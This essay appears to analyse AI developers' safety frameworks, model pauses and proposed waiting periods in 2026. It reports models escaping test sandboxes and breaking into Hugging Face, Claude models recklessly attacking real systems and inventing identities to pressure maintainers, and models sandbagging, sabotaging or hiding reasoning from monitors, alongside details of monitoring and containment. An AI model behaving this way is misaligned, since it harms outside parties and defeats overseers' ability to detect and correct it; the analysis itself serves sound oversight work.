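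OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. Its *Safety* news page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The system card for GPT-6.2, a safety report published with the model on 17 November, still rates models as High or Critical in the same three categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers much the same ground as the promised rewrite, from sandboxes in research to protections after release, but as an explanation of how the company manages risk, not as a new framework.

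In May 2026, OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework is therefore still the document to judge OpenAI by.

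OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it still used the 2025 wording of the threshold when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026.

### The self-improvement threshold in numbers

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is meant to detect the feedback loop in AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is causing a generation of model improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace.

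The framework does not define "several months". If it means six, the amount of progress that takes place before the lagging indicator is satisfied is

5 × 6 months = 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

OpenAI's own example leads to the same result. If four weeks is one fifth of the usual time for a generation, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Six months, or 26 weeks, at the faster pace would produce six and a half generations, which would have taken 130 weeks, or 30 months, at the 2024 pace.

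The total is sensitive to what "several" means and to what happens during the wait:

| Pace, relative to 2024 | Duration | Progress, in months at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 5 times | 3 months | 15 |
| Steady at 5 times | 6 months | 30 |
| Doubling smoothly from 5 to 10 times | 6 months | about 43 |
| Steady at 2 times | 6 months | 12 |

These figures exclude the climb to five times the 2024 pace. If the pace rose evenly from one to five times the 2024 level over half a year, it would average three times that level, and the climb would add another 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace. A safeguard designed for the model at the start of this period would have to work for models several generations later.

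This delay is the first complaint in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates the delay at roughly three years of progress, slightly more than the 30 months, and expects the pace to keep rising quickly past five times unless something stops it. It notes that Anthropic used a threshold of two times instead. The difference matters in practice now because METR estimates that Anthropic's current pace is about twice its earlier rate. The two companies' measures and baselines differ, so this does not show that Anthropic has crossed its own line. But a two-times threshold would at least be under discussion now, when five times would still look far off.

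The post also objects that nobody could tell when the condition had been met. OpenAI has no published definition of a generation's worth of improvement and no method for deciding that two steps are equivalent. Even the best-measured trends are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining algorithms take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the measurement error, but this goes too far, since even the highest of METR's figures for Anthropic, 2.9 times, is well short of five. A sustained fivefold acceleration would probably be visible to anyone with the internal data. The wording gives no guidance on harder cases, such as a fourfold acceleration or a fivefold one that has lasted ten weeks.

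The third complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, outside organisations tested for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. This is awkward because self-improvement is the danger outsiders are least able to see, since most of the evidence is the speed of the company's own research.

The best reply to the post is that either indicator is enough to trigger the halt. A superhuman research agent would trigger it at once, however fast or slow progress had been, and the lagging indicator is a backstop. Such an agent could well come first, although the post dismisses this indicator as too late to be useful. Experiments need computing power, so a company might have the agent for months before its models improved five times as fast. OpenAI also doesn't have to wait for proof, because the framework requires extra safeguards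 during development for a model that the company *forecasts* will reach a Critical level. OpenAI has acted early at least once. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on Astra when the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. Requiring several months of rapid progress prevents a halt when one lucky breakthrough makes a single generation arrive early.

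The reply is more convincing on lateness than on vagueness. "Superhuman research scientist" has no defined test, and OpenAI's agents already succeed far more often at some research tasks than at others. If an agent were superhuman at running experiments but poor at choosing them, OpenAI could reasonably decide that it met the threshold or that it didn't. The early action on Astra is good evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it is worried, but it concerned hacking, where a perfect test score is hard to dispute.

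The lower threshold, High, offers only a little protection in the meantime. A model is High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at this level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. The framework's only specific requirement for self-improvement at the High level is strong security, mainly against theft of the model. OpenAI went further by increasing its monitoring and checking the model's alignment. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the rating, but does not expect those steps to be enough when it matters most.

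The LessWrong post proposes replacing the present wording with a commitment that OpenAI would halt when a model's "time horizon" passed two months, as measured by an independent body. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A good researcher needs roughly two months to produce a paper for a leading AI conference, and the post projected that models would reach that horizon in about two years at the May 2026 rate of growth. The post calls the number somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that METR has found long tasks increasingly hard to measure, so it could be difficult to tell precisely when a model passes the limit. The proposal would still improve on the present wording, because the argument over what counts would take place before anyone had a model to release.

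### Biology, where tests stop giving clear answers

Anthropic has two biology thresholds, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A model reaches the lower threshold, for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, for novel weapons, if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately well-funded team with expert support to make something far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

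Testing was easy when models were weak. A model that could not answer questions about laboratory methods could hardly guide someone through them, so its failure was good evidence of safety. When a model passes, the result is much harder to interpret. The model may be dangerous, or the questions may have covered only what books can teach, while making a weapon also takes practical skill, materials and luck. Companies cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks and have to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

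In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold then in force for help with such weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. By September 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's system card.

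In November 2026, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in a review of the model, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that capability tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

OpenAI's tests help explain his doubt. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that bear on original research. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty. In a third, run by Sequitur Research, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated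 laboratory and designs checks on its own work.

These are sensible substitutes, and OpenAI calls them exploratory, but 21 results are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. If each counted as one yes-or-no prediction and the model got 15 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 50% to 86%. A model at the lower end would do no better than a coin toss, while a researcher who was right 86% of the time would waste very few experiments. A test of that size could therefore miss a large jump in ability between one model and the next. The simulated laboratory has a different limitation, because it leaves out physical problems such as spills, dying cultures and mould.

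GPT-6.2's scores were also odd. They fell slightly on the tests for the High biology level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level, although OpenAI was releasing its most capable models yet for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz wondered whether this was partly because the models recognized the tests or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI rated the models High in biology, and Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved a Critical rating, though he was not certain.

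A company that cannot rule out a danger can either treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI first did with Astra's hacking ability, or treat it as not crossed until stronger evidence appears. The burden of the required safeguards may influence the choice. A company that already has filters against known weapons loses little by applying them to one more model, whereas declaring the higher threshold crossed would require protections that are harder to build and might delay a release. OpenAI's framework allows either approach in biology because it bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

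A framework could remove some of this freedom by setting the burden of proof in advance. For novel weapons, it might require the stronger safeguards unless a named group of outside biologists agreed that the model fell short of the threshold. The biologists could still misjudge the model, but unlike the developer, they would not be waiting to release it.

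## Delaying training and holding back models until safeguards improve

When a company finds that its safeguards have fallen behind its models, it can stop some of its work until the safeguards catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. Their decisions go beyond the plans described in a framework by showing which work each company was willing to pause, for how long, and what persuaded it to resume.

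### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. As usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards. Without being asked, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. The prototype did most of the damage.

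In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the models ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or customer data.

The models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. It then brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour.

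OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. By 26 May, models in training had found an unauthorized way onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the same kind of hacking test as in July, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later models were back on the internet through a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

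OpenAI had already tried a small version of stopping until safeguards improved. The attempt failed because the company considered it enough to fix the weaknesses it knew about before restarting. Such fixes are poor evidence that no other weaknesses exist, especially when the test is meant to measure how well a model finds them.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI first halted any run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads individually to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

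On 7 August, OpenAI said that after several days of tests on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of hacking risks. Months earlier, Anthropic had responded to similar risks by delaying a model's general release.

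Some Astra training and testing already met the new standard, so it continued. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This order is sensible because a pause that also stopped safety research would use up time without improving the safeguards.

The new environments more strongly isolate any program that a model writes. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that a single break-in should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring changed more. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor some runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever Astra uses tools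 for any purpose. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

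This reverses the default, because staff on call would now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue. In June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. An hour is also far better than eleven days. But the hour starts only when the detectors flag something, and a group of fast agents can do a lot in that time.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates the amount because a cluster also does work that needs no such monitoring. Monitoring is still a large recurring expense that OpenAI will keep paying long after the pause.

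The August announcement only loosely described what would end the hold on the largest run. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence it needed, or from which tests. The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. If the hold began as soon as OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, it lasted 39 days at most.

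### How OpenAI came to release Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level, which it had been unable to rule out in August. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them.

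Two days later, OpenAI released the model. The Preparedness Framework permits the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that this model's safeguards did, and published some of its evidence.

On misuse, it tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That cuts the failure rate from 41% to 8.5%, or almost fivefold. An attacker can keep trying, though. If every attempt were independent and had the same 8.5% chance, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

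1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as filters outside the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. But the calculation explains why the company did not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI based a misalignment test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting but forbidden targets within reach. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A limited number of tests can miss rare failures, though. A model with no failures in 100 tests, for instance, could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra's behaviour still raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's.

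The pause led to wider monitoring, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, the model it replaced. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replies that this happened mainly under instruction, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both points fairly describe how Astra normally behaves, but the monitors are there for when good behaviour fails, and in those cases they are less reliable for Astra than for Sol.

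OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work got the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a much smaller group of testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI admits in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

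### Mythos and Anthropic's own incidents

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's release to the earlier, restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. According to Parameter (2026), it introduced Mythos about a week into April, but only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. General release followed in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking.

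*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei gave this history in October while answering a critic. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Going four months without general sales of its best model was a real cost to the company.

Holding back Mythos benefited the public by giving defenders with early access time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. This advantage was bound to be temporary. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the partners had about six months from the April launch. Such a delay is most useful when defenders act during it, because a company that holds back its own model cannot stop others from releasing comparable ones.

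Restricting customer access did not address what the models might do in tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Gangwar (2026) mentions this incident in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* as part of the background to Anthropic's later delays. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which a Mythos model invented online identities to pressure the people running an open-source project.

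OpenAI's models defeated controls meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake and its models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A person in their position might also attack a real company in good faith, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Correct settings would have prevented these break-ins but would not have made the models less reckless.

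### Anthropic's three delays

News reports tended to conflate several precautions that Amodei disclosed in an essay of 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a six-week delay to a model's public release, and the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to a release. But the passages they report describe three separate delays, and the six weeks apply only to pretraining. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) has a more accurate title.

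Anthropic delayed some general releases because of concerns about misuse, which it guards against partly with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It found that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes Amodei, and held the releases back until it could improve the classifiers. Amodei did not specify the standard or give a date.

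Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei did not name the model or say how many employees could use it in the meantime. This delay is probably the most unusual of the three measures, because customers would not have noticed if Anthropic had skipped it.

The third delay moved the start of pretraining for the next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full paragraph in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Current Claude models stayed available throughout (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

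Anthropic also tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. In the months before the essay, it had transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. According to Nolan, they moved indefinitely, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that these transfers make the announcement more than a delay.

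Dearnaley has a point, since a transfer moves people from capabilities work to safety work and can last much longer than six weeks. How much it slows Anthropic depends on what share of the capabilities teams has moved and how much of their former work AI agents can take over.

The effect of the pretraining delay itself is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities, and got a median of two to three days. Lifland, whose organisation, the AI Futures Project, favours a pause in AI research, thinks this is slightly too low.

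A six-week delay can matter little because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and their agents spend those weeks looking for better ways to train models, and the January run can use whatever they find. Anthropic mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from getting the new model six weeks sooner.

When Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", he is referring to Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Both assessments could be right, in which case Anthropic made a large commercial sacrifice to delay dangerous capabilities very little. The better argument for the measure is that alignment and security will have improved by the time training starts, which depends on what the company gets done by January.

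### Deciding when to start again

In each of these cases, the company that stopped the work also judges, or judged, when it could resume. The table compares what each company said would have to change before work resumed.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | What had to improve | Published condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Runs for models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | Isolation, monitoring, evidence of alignment | More evidence of alignment; no figure |
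| OpenAI: Astra, August to September 2026 | Internal work below the new security standard; the release, for some weeks | Internal work that met the standard | Containment, monitoring, resistance to misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Anthropic: Mythos, February to June 2026 | General release | Use by cyber-defence partners, from April | Safeguards against hacking | Stronger safeguards; no figure |
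| Anthropic: new frontier models, disclosed November 2026 | Some general releases | Sale of existing models | Misuse classifiers | Anthropic's own standard; no figure |
| Anthropic: one frontier model, disclosed November 2026 | Full internal deployment | Limited internal use and testing | Monitoring and controls | None |
| Anthropic: next model, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Pretraining | Other research; sale of existing models | Security of model weights, alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

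None of the companies' statements gave a measurable condition in advance. OpenAI came closest with Astra, because it published test results alongside its decision. Readers can examine those results and disagree with the conclusion, which they cannot yet do with Anthropic's classifiers. But a company that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one its model has met, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if the model had refused 85% of the jailbreaks instead of 91.5%.

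In August, OpenAI could have set a proper restart test by announcing that the largest run would stay on hold until monitoring covered every run with tools and an outside team had tried for two weeks to break out of the new environment and failed. It could also have set a standard for the model's behaviour. For example, to be 95% confident that a model goes for forbidden targets less than once in 1,000 tries, a company needs about 3,000 tests in a row without an attempt. Automated testing makes that number practical, although the result would mean little if the model recognised the tests.

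Publishing such conditions carries risks, because details of the controls could help an attacker and a description of the tests could end up in the next model's training data. Neither risk applies to publishing the pass mark. A company might also learn during the pause that its test was the wrong one, but it could then announce and explain the change.

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking training or deployment until safeguards are good enough, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. This argument works if someone else sets the standard, but a company that sets its own and is under pressure to restart has as much reason to lower the standard as to improve its safeguards. Lifland, who prefers limits on computing power, thinks contested judgement calls are probably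 unavoidable anyway, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

### Whether a model is safer inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies about whether to release future models. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people would reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones.

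It is hard to tell how common these views are, because the sources are anonymous and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the problem in the replies Mills quotes. Outsiders also have some evidence of how advanced the unreleased models are, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse. A company knows its employees, can watch what they do with the model and can take away their access. It doesn't know most of its customers, and with enough of them, someone will find even a rare jailbreak. If the main worry about a model is that it would help a stranger build a weapon, withholding it makes sense.

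A developer can still lose control of a model it has held back from release, as the break-in at Hugging Face involving the internal-only prototype showed. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the same models were more dangerous in its own test environment than they would have been in customers' hands.

The difference was partly deliberate, because such tests run without the usual safeguards. Researchers also give internal models long tasks and powerful tools, and they get the newest models before anyone understands them well. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version of it for the monitors. Such deception could do the most lasting harm inside the company, close to its most sensitive systems.

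Keeping a model secret also prevents independent researchers from looking for its flaws and deprives defenders of a tool. Anthropic reduced both problems by releasing Mythos only to selected partners. Some of the people in Mills's account favour a similar compromise, in which companies keep the frontier model to themselves but offer outsiders some of its abilities through products for particular fields.

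Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The evidence from Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which leaves open what happens to a powerful model before release.

OpenAI's practice goes further than that reply. For Astra and similar models, the company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, which addresses the danger more directly than delaying a launch. Anthropic's limits on the internal use of one of its frontier models serve the same purpose. These measures are hard to keep up because the employees who most want a new model are often the researchers building its successor, and every week without it slows them down.

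## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one

One way to handle that pressure is to set in advance how long researchers must wait before using a new model. In November 2026, Amodei proposed such a waiting period as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and announced a short version for Anthropic. A fixed number of days looks easier to follow than a capability threshold. The harder part is specifying which models and work it covers.

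### What the rules require

After training any new model that, in Amodei's words, "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the company can use the new model for safety and security work immediately. Its researchers can also keep using older Claude models for any purpose.

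The law that Amodei suggests would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, take this wait to run from the end of training, as Anthropic's does. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

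Amodei favors a waiting period because AI can help with AI research to varying degrees. At one end, AI companies have for years let models write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks no company should attempt. It is hard to say where between these the danger begins. A waiting period avoids that question by limiting when the newest model may help rather than how much.

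Two other proposals specify when the waiting period would begin, which Amodei left open. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would count from the last change to the weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but also list its loopholes.

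| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law | annawang's design | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Not yet set |
| Clock starts | After training | After training, as Gould and Bostock read it | When the developer files the hash | When the weights last changed |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Model families with a version substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait | Models above a fixed amount of training compute, at the biggest developers |
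| Allowed during the wait | Everything except capabilities research | Work that does not improve future frontier models | Safety testing; further training of the same model | Further training, evaluation, sale to customers, safety and security work |

annawang's design is the strictest about use. It would keep the new model out of safety *research* as well as capabilities research, and allow only tests of the model itself.

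The length of the wait could change under either of Amodei's versions. Anthropic may increase its 14 days over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but it could also shorten or end an experiment. Under the proposed law, a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. annawang gives a good reason to allow this: some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or a task runs for a long time.

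### How much delay a wait causes

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because research continues in the meantime. A simple illustration gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of *w* days, researchers carry on with the old model and do *w* days of work at the old speed. With the new model they would have needed only *w*/*s* days for the same work. The next model therefore arrives later by

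w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.1 | about 1 day | about 5 days | about 8 days |
| s = 1.5 | about 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| s = 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These numbers assume that work continues at the old model's speed during the wait. If research stopped, the delay would be the full *w* days. If researchers saved tasks for the wait that the new model couldn't help with, such as repairing a computing cluster, the delay would be shorter than the formula gives.

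At present, a single new model probably speeds up work by less than a factor of two. METR found that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but it was comparing two periods with several models each, so one model would usually account for only part of the gain.

The delays add up over several generations of models. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days then postpone that point by 84 days. If research continued at half speed during the waits, as in the illustration with *s* = 2, the delay would be only 42 days.

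Detailed modelling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

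The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But the conclusion that the delay would be weeks or months does not depend much on the details. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hopes that pacing will provide an extra year or two.

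### The case for a guaranteed period of review

The better argument for the rule is that it gives people a fixed time to examine a model before it influences its successor, however fast models become. If a new model made research ten times as fast and a company put it to work at once, by the end of a two-week review the company would have done as much research as used to take 140 days. Any hidden fault in the model could by then have affected a great deal of code. With a waiting period, the reviewers finish before that research begins.

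Anthropic's fourteen-day wait is short for a review. In July 2026 OpenAI took eleven days to notice suspicious activity after its models had reached the internet, and investigated only after that. A company that discovered a similar problem on the eleventh day of the wait would have three days left to understand it. Sixty days would leave time to find a fault, retrain the model and test it again.

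In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction in check. The comparison fits in one respect, because the wait limits how fast a chain can grow when each model helps to build the next. If every model has to wait *w* days before it can help build another, the chain can have at most 365/*w* links in a year: 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The limit has little effect while major models take months to build, but it would matter a lot if AI agents could produce a better model every few days.

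Lifland and colleagues take a similar view in their analysis of SB 27. They say such waits are good at slowing progress once AI research is fully automated, but for an immediate slowdown they favor a cap on the computing power that companies spend on research. Anthropic's small experiment is therefore more useful than the delay it causes suggests, because the company can learn how to run the rule before depending on it. Lifland also counts this practice as a benefit.

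However, a waiting period alone ensures time for someone to raise an objection but does not require anyone to use that time well. As Amodei words Anthropic's rule, the new model becomes available for capabilities research on the fifteenth day, whatever the test results. Anthropic can still restrict the model under its other policies, as it did when it delayed one model's full internal deployment.

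### When the clock starts

"After training" could refer to several dates, because a developer follows pretraining with reinforcement learning, saves many intermediate versions called checkpoints, and may keep adjusting the model for months. Anthropic decides which version counts as the trained model. If it chose an early one, much of the 14 days could pass during finishing work that staff would have done anyway. Similarly, if a company normally tests a model for ten days before its researchers may use it, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

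Read literally, Anthropic's promise applies only to the days after training ends. It therefore also leaves out the period during training, when the unfinished model may already be better at research than any finished one.

annawang's design deals with both problems. No checkpoint may do anything beyond safety testing until the full wait has passed since the developer filed its hash. The filing gives a date that the company cannot move afterwards, and any change to the weights produces a different hash, so a developer can't register one model and use another.

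However, the rule penalises late repairs. If engineers corrected a fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait, the repaired model would have to start the wait again, as it would under SB 27, so a company might prefer to leave a small fault alone. As an alternative, annawang considers starting the clock from any earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the final one, but then someone has to judge what is similar. annawang's design would also let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, to deal with a specific incident such as a model that is already causing damage.

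### Small upgrades, small models and other people's research

Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which raises the question of which model to compare them with. Suppose a company improves its model by 3% ten times in a row and the law counts 10% as significant. (Capability has no agreed unit, so these percentages are only illustrative.) If regulators compare each version with the one before it, none of the ten has to wait, although the last is 34% better than the original. annawang would compare each version with the last model to *complete* a wait, so the fourth upgrade, nearly 13% better than the original, would trigger a new wait.

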